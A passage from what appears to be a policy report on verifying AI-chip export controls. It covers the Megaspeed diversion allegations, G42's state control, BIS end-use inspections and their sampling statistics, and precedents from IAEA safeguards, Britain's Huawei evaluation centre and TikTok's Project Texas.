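The counts of imported, installed and stored chips each need their own evidence. An investigator who only subtracts installed chips from imported ones will count chips sitting in a warehouse as smuggled. The import figure may also be too high, because a server that moves between affiliates in two countries can appear twice in trade records, and a dollar total for Nvidia hardware may include networking equipment.

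An investigator who can't count chips can compare the imports with the electricity available to run them. Suppose, for illustration, that all US$4.6 billion went on older servers costing $35,000 per chip and drawing 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. That would buy about 131,000 chips, which would need about 197 megawatts. The same money spent on newer racks, at $55,000 and 2.2 kilowatts per chip, would buy about 84,000 chips, which would need about 184 megawatts. The number of chips is very uncertain, but the power requirement hardly changes, because the more expensive chips also use more electricity. If Megaspeed could show only 60 megawatts of capacity, most of the hardware would have to be somewhere else or switched off.

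US officials noticed a gap of this kind between the chips imported and the data-centre capacity Megaspeed had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The disclosed capacity may be incomplete, because Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix rents space in data centres there, and rented space may not appear in any public list. The gap was a good reason to demand the leases and electricity bills, but it doesn't prove that chips went to China.

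The ministry also said it never granted Speedmatrix the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025 for exports of high-end US AI chips, Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reports. It is now checking with customs whether any of the imported chips left the country. Any export by Speedmatrix after July 2025 would have been unauthorised, but the lack of a permit doesn't show that no chips were exported, and earlier exports didn't need one.

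Accounts also differ on when Megaspeed stopped buying chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and Cotton's letter says orders to Nvidia ended that summer. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Both accounts could be right if subsidiaries bought from distributors or if earlier orders arrived late. Invoices from the server makers would show when the buying stopped.

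C4ADS also found public documents showing 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about US$13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, according to the group. C4ADS argues that these totals almost certainly understate the trade. This is very plausible, since smugglers rarely describe their goods accurately. The documented shipments show that the route exists, but they are worth about 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports, so they provide almost no evidence about whether Megaspeed used it.

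### The rack in Shanghai

The most specific evidence emerged from loan documents in November 2026. Bloomberg's report, carried in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, describes filings in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a server rack as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The rack was at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and found that it matched a rack made by the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte, containing 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Sending these chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

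The evidence is persuasive because it was produced for a loan secured on real equipment, not for a licensor, and neither the borrower nor the bank seems to have expected an American to read it. The borrower may still have exaggerated. A fraudster can copy a serial number from a photograph, and the warranty match only shows that Gigabyte made such a rack.

Megaspeed's connection with the site is weaker. IBTimes UK reports that Alice Huang had ties to companies that invested in the project. It also reports that Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project in 2024 to illustrate its largest data centre, without saying which country the data centre was in. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed and calls the relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent the rack there.

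Gigabyte's sales records could narrow this down a great deal. They would show who first bought the rack, and they are in Taiwan, where Beijing can't alter them. Bloomberg asked Gigabyte who the buyer was, but the company declined to answer. If the buyer was a Megaspeed affiliate, the case for diversion would become very strong. If it was an unrelated distributor in another country, investigators would have to trace the rack through each later sale.

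### Singapore's inquiry and the spying allegation

Singapore's police had opened their own investigation in February 2025. They suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, and wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country. The ministry says the police couldn't rely on what the companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the shipments began and ended.

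Some of those records belonged to Supermicro, a US server maker. According to the ministry, Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, and repeated requests to the US Department of Justice and the FBI since September 2025 brought little help. If this account is right, a partner government investigating the same servers could not get evidence that was held in the licensor's own country and that China could neither forge nor withhold. The US government may have had reasons for not helping more, such as protecting a criminal case.

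In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning about her inaccurate statements, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The finding covers only Huang and only offences over the declarations. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

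The espionage allegation against Huang comes from US intelligence, and Singapore did not investigate her for it. According to the Associated Press, the New York Times reported that US agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing. China calls the accusation groundless. Public attention grew after reports of an affair between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is no relation. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that US officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. In the same report, US Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy.

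Even a firm answer would leave much of the licensing question open. An intelligence service might recruit an executive to learn about Nvidia's plans and have no interest in her company's servers. A company can also smuggle chips purely for profit, with no intelligence service involved.

### The blacklisting and the promised census

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries to the Entity List. It had to name each company separately because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The document names no chips or recipients, and the listing shouldn't be read as a finding that diversion took place. A licensor can still reasonably act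 on a risk, because proof may arrive years after the hardware has gone.

The decision came more than a year after the check in Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Democratic lawmakers were asking whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. At the end of November, neither US department had announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

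Megaspeed had promised on 12 November that a US law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export law. A good census could settle the narrowest question, whether the imported chips are still where they should be. It would have to start from the serial numbers in the sellers' records, because Megaspeed's own list could leave out missing chips. Inspectors would also need to visit all the sites at about the same time, so that nobody could move racks between buildings ahead of them.

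A law firm working for Megaspeed owes its duties to Megaspeed, which can usually keep the firm's advice confidential. If the census results are bad, the company may decide not to publish them. The census will be much more credible if BIS receives the serial numbers directly and can send its own staff to check a random sample. Even then, it would count the chips on only one date and would not show who had rented them or who controlled the company.

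### G42's acknowledged control

No one disputes that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is in charge of G42. He has been the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2016 and is a brother of the country's president. Microsoft quoted him as G42's chairman in April 2024, when it announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

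G42's other shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Silver Lake, a US private-equity firm. G42 isn't listed on a stock exchange, and a complete breakdown of its shares isn't public. For most purposes, knowing the exact percentages would make little difference to a licensor, because G42's chairman holds one of the most senior security posts in the state.

The same man chairs MGX, a technology investment company that Abu Dhabi's government announced in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. MGX has since invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI named it as one of the first equity funders of Stargate, its data-centre project. A company that licenses models may therefore be checking on an operator whose chairman also oversees one of its investors, which gives it a financial reason not to check thoroughly.

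### The alleged China links and the divestments

The US government worried that American technology would pass through G42 to China. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies such as Huawei. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. He alleged that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to a network of companies that supported China's military. G42 denied the allegations.

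By then G42 had begun to cut its ties to China. Xiao said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and in February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its holdings in China, including a stake in ByteDance.

An engineer can fairly easily check that Chinese equipment has gone by walking through a data centre, but a sale of shares is harder to check. Press reports later in 2024 said that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company also overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the fund that held G42's Chinese investments. If so, G42 could truthfully say that it no longer managed those investments, even though Sheikh Tahnoon, its chairman, was still connected to them. A licensor who cares about the chairman's interests would also need to examine his other companies, which have not asked for a licence and have no obligation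 to answer.

The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the Entity List. In November 2025 it authorised the company to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

### What is left to verify at G42

When an operator acknowledges who controls it, the licensor avoids a long search through registers but still has to find out what runs on the machines and who uses them. A 2026 US rule on chips for the UAE and Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 both set conditions on these points.

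Some kinds of evidence also become less useful, such as a certificate from G42 to a licensor that no security body uses a particular cluster. With an ordinary company, the worry would be that the security services might secretly force a manager to lie. G42's chairman could give that instruction himself, without any legal order. The certificate may be true, but it is not independent evidence because it reflects what the chairman is willing to say.

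The UAE's open control of G42 has one advantage for Washington, which would know whom to confront if G42 broke its promises. The UAE could hardly blame a rogue company. It also wants many more chips, so its leaders have a lot to lose from a proven breach. But that only deters breaches that someone is likely to discover.

Better evidence could come from parties that don't work for the chairman. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, a large data-centre complex that OpenAI announced in May 2025, G42 builds the site while OpenAI and Oracle operate the computing. If these companies keep their own access logs in the United States, Emirati officials can't rewrite them. The staff and buildings are still in Abu Dhabi, so the logs are useful only if they also cover what local employees do.

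The same problem would exist if G42 were a US company. A US company that supplies a model to a data centre run by the US military also knows exactly who is in charge, but it can't work out from that what the model is being used for.

### Which records would settle each case

The two cases call for different records, and those records are in different hands.

| Question | Megaspeed | G42 |
|---|---|---|
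| Who controls the operator? | Loan agreements and any side agreements about Swiftdata's shares, held by creditors and shareholders | Acknowledged |
| Are the chips still in place? | Sellers' serial numbers from the United States and Taiwan, matched to a count in Malaysia | Sellers' serial numbers, matched to a count in the UAE |
| Who uses them? | Customer contracts and account logs, held by Megaspeed and its tenants | Access logs, held partly by US companies where they run the machines |
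| Did a security service give orders? | Messages between Chinese officials and the managers, if any exist | Instructions from the chairman or his office, if any exist |

The sellers' records of serial numbers, held outside China and the UAE, are the strongest evidence available in either case. But inspectors would have to enter the building and count the hardware to check it against those records. Malaysia has said it is investigating Speedmatrix, so its government may help inspectors. In the UAE, inspectors would need permission from a government whose national security adviser chairs the operator.

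Only the last question in the table depends mainly on intelligence. Intelligence provides the most direct evidence of whether a security service directs a company, because an intercepted message can reveal an order that appears in no register or contract. An agency can also intercept messages without the consent of the operator or the host state.

Outsiders can't check an intercept, however. They hear about it from an official who describes it to a reporter, and they don't know whether the person intercepted was boasting, what else was said in the conversation or why the official chose to talk. The agency can't publish the original without revealing how it intercepted the conversation. Several newspapers may carry the story, but they may all depend on the same classified report. The reported disagreement over Huang suggests that even officials with access to the evidence can interpret it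 differently.

A company that licenses a model is in a worse position than a government because it sees such intelligence only if an agency chooses to brief it. If the operator works for that agency's government, the agency may have strong reasons not to. Intelligence is most useful to other licensors when it gives them something they can check themselves. For example, an agency that has heard of a diverted shipment could pass on a serial number and a date.

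## Physical inspection of data centres

A licensor with a list of serial numbers still needs someone to enter the building and look for the machines. For goods exported under US rules, that person is usually a BIS official conducting an *end-use check*, a visit or inquiry by the licensing government to confirm where the goods are and who uses them. The official needs the host state's permission to visit and the operator's help to get in.

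### How a check works

BIS makes pre-licence checks to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications to find out whether the goods are where they should be. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an export compliance specialist starts by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually from a US embassy, then arranges the visit with the host government.

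How much notice an operator gets depends largely on how quickly that government agrees to the check. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, summarised on JD Supra, a check must take place within 60 days of the request. An operator can therefore have nearly two months' warning before BIS starts to penalise it for the delay.

At the site, the officer compares the goods with the export papers and the terms of any licence, then recommends one of three ratings. *Favourable* means the user is keeping to the rules. *Unfavourable* means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. *Unverified* means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company or explain where the goods were. BIS is supposed to put companies rated unfavourable or unverified on an internal watch list, and to open an investigative lead after an unfavourable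 result.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning they found signs of a violation, and left 94 unverified. The specialists did not select the checks at random, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all shipments was in order. The specialists also didn't follow a consistent method. The auditors found that one searched the past 12 months of transactions, another went back five years, and none had made a risk assessment.

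### What follows a refusal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can add a foreign company to its public *Unverified List* when it can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. Those reasons include a host government's refusal to cooperate, according to the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, an up-to-date but unofficial online text of the rule.

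A company on the Unverified List can still buy US goods. If a sale needs no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company names the end use and end user and agrees to cooperate with checks on goods from any transaction in the past five years. This adds little for a data centre that buys high-end AI chips, since those already need a licence for many countries. Being moved to the Entity List is a more serious threat. Under the 2022 policy, BIS begins that process if the host government still prevents a check 60 days after the company was added to the Unverified List.

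The company is therefore penalised for its government's refusal, even if it would have let the inspectors in. This gives the host state a reason to allow visits, and it seems to have worked in China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, who said that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy. BIS completed over 130 in the following year. But the threat works only on companies that want more US goods. A security service that cares more about keeping a site secret than about its next shipment of chips can accept the listing.

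### The number of checks and officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods and does not show how many of the checks were at data centres.

Export control officers carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) put the number of these officers overseas at 12 in June 2025, which would mean about 135 checks each per year. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, from July 2026, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked Congress to fund 65. The counts of 12 and 25 may not cover exactly the same jobs. Officers often cover several countries each, and dozens of countries have none, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would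 Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

Staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes US exports, also carry out some checks. GAO, Congress's auditor, has warned that the two agencies lack guidance on separating duties that may conflict. An official whose main job is to help US companies sell abroad may not want to accuse one of their large customers.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 7 for every 100,000 recorded exports. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it was, since the exports presumably include many ordinary goods that need no inspection. More worryingly, the bureau never carried out 23 of the 642, and its managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other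 cases, the bureau had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on its watch list.

Smuggling appears to be large compared with this effort. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

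### China's terms for visits

In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on procedures for end-use visits. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) announced the agreement but did not publish the procedures. eWeek describes the agreement as classified, so outsiders can't check how much notice it gives China or which rooms an officer may enter.

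Nazak Nikakhtar, who once worked on export controls at the Commerce Department, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely restricted the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

The auditors list 84 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2021, when China was allowing none, according to Kurland. Both could be right if the checks were in Hong Kong, or if the 84 include checks that BIS selected but could not carry out. A licensor who sees only a combined total should ask how many visits took place in mainland China.

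### How many servers to check

An inspector rarely has time to examine every server, and a random sample can be enough. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 servers and 2% of them, or 100, are missing. Each time the inspector picks a server at random, there is a 98% chance that it is there. The chance of finding at least one gap in 150 picks is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

If 2% of a site's servers are missing, an inspector who checks 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and the size of the site hardly matters. But if 100 servers were missing from a site with 50,000, the missing share would be only 0.2%. The chance would fall to 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 1,500 servers to bring it back to 95%. With eight chips each, 100 servers contain 800 chips, more than enough for a security service to run a finished model.

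Time limits also restrict how many servers an officer can check. If finding and checking each server takes five minutes, an officer can check 48 in four hours. At the 5,000-server site, this gives a 62% chance of finding a gap.

These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the sample. If the operator chooses, it can show only servers from the 4,900 it still has, and the inspector would then have no chance of finding a gap, whether the sample was 150 servers or 4,000.

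An operator that learns beforehand which servers will be checked can do almost as well. A random sample of 150 will include about three missing servers on average, so the operator only has to bring back those three. If it knew only the date of the visit, it would have to bring back all 100 missing servers. An inspector who has to announce the visit can therefore still keep the sample secret by drawing it on arrival.

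The operator may also present substitutes for the missing servers. If *s* is the probability that a substitute passes examination, the chance of finding a gap becomes

1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − s))^150.

| Conditions of the check | Chance that 150 checks find a gap |
|---|---|
| Inspector draws the sample on arrival, no substitutes | 95% |
| Substitutes pass half the time | 78% |
| Substitutes pass nine times in ten | 26% |
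| Substitutes always pass | 0% |
| Operator chooses the sample, or learns it in time to fill the gaps | 0% |

A larger sample helps against imperfect substitutes, but if they always pass, the inspector could examine every server on the site and find nothing.

### Matching serial numbers with the maker's records

The inspector also needs a list of servers to sample from. As with the census of Megaspeed's chips, this list should come from the sellers' records, because the operator could leave the 100 missing servers off its own list.

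Press figures quoted by Epoch AI suggest how useful a list of serial numbers from the sellers' records could have been at Megaspeed. Nvidia's visits found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, but at least 136,000 had been imported. If the two figures are comparable, about 37% of the chips were not at the sites Nvidia counted, and a random sample of ten serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector could then have asked about that particular chip, though it might have been in storage.

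Serial numbers also make substitution harder, because a substitute server must have a number that matches one sold to that operator as well as being the right model. If the same number turns up at two sites, at least one of the machines has a false number. But anyone can copy a printed label, so inspectors should also read the numbers stored in the machine's components and compare them with the maker's record of which parts went into which server.

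The maker's records have gaps too. A distributor may have resold the server without telling the maker, or a repair shop may have replaced a faulty chip. The records also depend on the honesty of the people who sell the servers.

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the US server maker Supermicro (Fortune, 2026). The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun over an alleged conspiracy to divert AI servers to China. According to BIS's annual report, the servers were worth $2.5 billion and went through companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used false records and staged inspections to mislead company compliance staff and US authorities (Converge Digest).

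None of this has been proved in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Agents also arrested Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress about the indictment and did not mention a trial or conviction.

If the allegations are true, inspectors can visit a site and miss a very large deception. Liaw was an executive vice president and board member of the company that sold the servers. A licensor should therefore get serial numbers from the chip maker as well as the server maker, rather than rely on one company's staff.

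Epoch AI also quotes prosecutors as saying in the indictment that the buyer, apparently not Megaspeed, lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was ordering. An inspector could have checked this by comparing the orders with the available floor space and electricity, which is simpler than deciding whether a particular server is genuine.

### Why a correct count says little about users

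Even if every serial number matches, the licensor knows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. An officer checking a machine tool can look at the parts it makes, but a server looks the same whether it is drafting letters for a bank or sorting intercepted messages for an army, and its users may be in another country.

US licences for chips bound for China require licensees to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. The institute considers end use inside China "structurally very difficult" to verify, because chips can move after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China deliberately mixes military and civilian work. Counting the chips helps only with the first of these problems.

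Inspectors may still notice a locked room or a cable to a network that nobody will identify, and can question the staff. Baker and colleagues include interviews among the methods that need little new technology, but note that the results depend on how well accomplices can lie. In China, the secrecy duties in the National Intelligence Law would also discourage staff from answering truthfully.

### Nuclear inspections at state-controlled sites

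The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to inspect sites run by governments that may be hiding something. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq checked the nuclear material the government had declared, at the places it had declared. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and reported no diversion of that material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a secret weapons programme. Some of the work had been done in other buildings at Tuwaitha, where the earlier inspectors had no routine right to look for it.

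Inspectors in North Korea uncovered a false declaration. In 1992 the government reported that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant, and laboratories abroad found a mixture of isotopes that pointed to several rounds of separation over several years. Satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded access to both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

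The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to any building on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two. Inspectors can also take environmental samples and, in some circumstances, visit other places. These powers apply only in states that accept the protocol, and those states may still shield sensitive equipment from view. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, have much lighter obligations and can exclude their military sites from inspection.

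### How far the comparison holds for chips

The Iraqi case applies directly to data centres. Inspectors who may enter only Hall A can count every machine there and still miss undeclared machines that a security service runs in Hall B. A licence that let inspectors enter every building on the site at a few hours' notice would close much of that gap, though the host state could still refuse them entry.

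Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in some ways. Plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk always have small measurement errors, whereas chips are discrete items that come from a few manufacturers and carry serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. They argue that if states let inspectors in, the inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to detect removals. The cameras would cover the time between visits, and remote location checks or long-term monitors inside the company might also do this.

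The operator's staff would be alone with those cameras for most of the year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes a standard like the IAEA's for governance hardware, which requires that tampering leave visible signs but not that it be impossible. This is more realistic than requiring tamper-proof equipment when the operator answers to a state, which can probably break into any device it holds. The standard also requires the licensor to treat a broken seal or a dead camera as serious, even when the operator has an innocent explanation.

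The comparison with nuclear inspections fails mainly when inspectors need to detect past use. At Yongbyon, the dust held evidence of nuclear work that had finished years earlier. Running an AI model for an intelligence service leaves no such residue, and the operator controls any logs that might record it.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough nuclear material for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it can plan its sampling around that figure. A licensor worried that a security service will query an existing model has no such figure, because a few servers may be enough and can run the queries without leaving their declared racks.

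Data centre inspections have a weaker legal basis than nuclear inspections. States that accept IAEA safeguards agree in advance to let inspectors in, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security usually has to ask each time and can only threaten to cut off supplies. A company that supplies a model to its own country's military has even less power. It can ask for a contractual right to visit, but the military decides who gets a security clearance and which rooms they may see.

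## Standing oversight of companies under state influence

Governments that feared a foreign state could direct a company have sometimes tried to monitor it year-round, rather than relying on inspections that last a day or two. Britain did so with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The United States negotiated a similar arrangement with TikTok but then rejected it. US regulators also inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies. None of these cases involved AI chips, but the overseers, like a chip exporter, depended on people subject to Chinese law for much of the evidence they needed.

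### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's analysts looked for security flaws in the equipment Huawei sold to British phone companies. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, but they needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services.

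Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted in 2013 that Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could be independent of the company's headquarters. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the centre's analysts, or at least much stronger oversight. The government chose stronger oversight, and in 2014 it set up an Oversight Board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The terms of reference, printed in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), gave GCHQ the final decision in any disagreement and put it in charge of appointing the centre's senior managers.

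GCHQ, the phone companies and the centre agreed each year's list of products to examine, and a GCHQ official signed it off. The aim was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence annually, covering matters such as its budget, its hiring and whether Huawei delivered equipment on time. The audit did not cover access to the building or its computers, so a good result didn't show that Huawei's headquarters couldn't get into them.

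### Matching source code to shipped software

Huawei's programmers write *source code*, which an engineer can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the machine code that runs on the equipment, which is very hard for people to read. The analysts in Banbury needed source code for most of their work, but inspecting it was useful only if the binaries in British networks came from the same code, because a supplier with something to hide could give the inspectors a clean version and ship another.

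*Reproducible builds* can rule this out. The supplier hands over the source code and the exact tools used to compile it. The inspectors compile the code on their own computers and compare the result with the binary installed in the network. They can do this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the two match, the supplier can't have put anything in the product that is missing from the source code, unless it hid something in the tools. The method does well on the test of reliability, because a false certificate or an order from a security service can't make two different binaries match.

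Huawei could not meet this standard for most of its products. Its headquarters had at first sent the centre only part of the source code, and had to deliver all of it again by December 2017. The analysts then found that compiling the same code twice could give different results. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build computers with material left over from earlier work, and tools whose output varied between runs. Although the centre was willing to accept binaries that were equivalent but not identical, it had succeeded with only one of four trial products, and no British phone company could use that version in its network.

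A year later the analysts had matched eight builds and were confident that they had inspected the software actually in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) nevertheless called this a "bespoke project" that Huawei might not be able to sustain. Huawei had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four phone companies. Matching one version gave the analysts little evidence about the others, so they had to examine each separately.

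Even a perfect match proves only that the binary came from the source code the inspectors hold. They still have to find any deliberate weakness in that code.

### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 it could give "only limited assurance", a judgement it repeated in 2019 and 2020. The Board's judgement changed because it had lost confidence in Huawei's engineering, not because it had caught China spying. The problems included Huawei's failure to produce repeatable builds and its use of old components that would soon lose normal support.

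The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies in 2018 alone. GCHQ's cyber security branch did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This is plausible, because many were basic mistakes such as leaving default passwords in place. But a competent saboteur would try to disguise a deliberate weakness as a basic mistake, and that weakness would be hard to recognise among several hundred unintended defects.

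The HCSEC Oversight Board took these discoveries as evidence that the oversight model was working. The discoveries show that the analysts had real access and were competent. Getting Huawei to improve was much harder than finding faults. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but by 2020 the Board had still not seen a satisfactory plan. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted good progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in quality.

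The 2021 report also gives examples of small ways a company can slow down its overseers. The centre's director had authority over money and staff under a letter that Huawei let lapse on 20 December 2020 and then renewed. Huawei also delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late, and a contractual matter limited GCHQ's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board was satisfied that none of this had harmed the centre's independence. But a company under orders to obstruct the inspectors could have used the same methods, and it would have been hard to tell the difference.

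US policy changed the arrangement more than the inspectors' findings did. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and later added its British subsidiary, which then included the centre. The analysts had trouble buying security tools, and in November 2020 Huawei and the British government moved the centre into a new company to escape the listing. Tighter US rules in May 2020 also threatened Huawei's supply of components. GCHQ feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products, and in July 2020 it advised phone companies to stop buying them. The British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* still listed the centre's new company as active in early 2024.

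### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. US officials worried that the Chinese government could use the app to collect sensitive data on tens of millions of Americans and covertly change what they saw (Justice Department, 2025). TikTok tried to address these concerns with Project Texas, a plan it offered to CFIUS, the foreign-investment committee, as a binding National Security Agreement.

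Under the August 2022 draft, a separate US subsidiary would hold Americans' data, and the US government would approve its directors. Oracle, a US cloud company, would store the data, inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app and send it to the app stores. Because Oracle would build the app itself, it would not need to match the source code with someone else's binary, the problem that had held up the analysts in Banbury. Outside auditors would check compliance, and the government could suspend the service after certain violations.

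US officials concluded that they could not verify compliance. They told the federal appeals court in Washington that TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a first review to take three years. Meanwhile, TikTok's engineers kept changing the code. The draft agreement would still have let ByteDance staff in China work on the recommendation system and let some categories of Americans' data leave the United States. Officials also said they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. In December 2022, ByteDance had admitted that employees improperly looked at US journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking to them.

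TikTok replied that the agreement did not depend on trust, since Oracle and the other outsiders would check compliance. It said it had already spent more than $2 billion on the plan, and that US officials had stopped negotiating seriously in 2022 without explaining what was wrong with it. TikTok's complaint about the talks is partly justified, since nobody tested the full arrangement. But the outsiders would mostly have been looking for violations in a system that ByteDance had designed and understood far better than they did.

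The talks failed, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose the US companies that hosted and distributed the app, as Ballotpedia's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* recounts. The appeals court upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It accepted the officials' judgement that they could not monitor the agreement adequately, although the government had acknowledged having no specific evidence of China manipulating what Americans saw on TikTok.

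The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law on 17 January. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) quotes the unanimous court's reference to TikTok's "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" and the sensitive data it collects. Both courts were deciding whether Congress had violated the right to free speech, and judges give the government a lot of latitude on national security. Their rulings show that officials had reasonable grounds to distrust the plan, but are weaker evidence that it would have failed.

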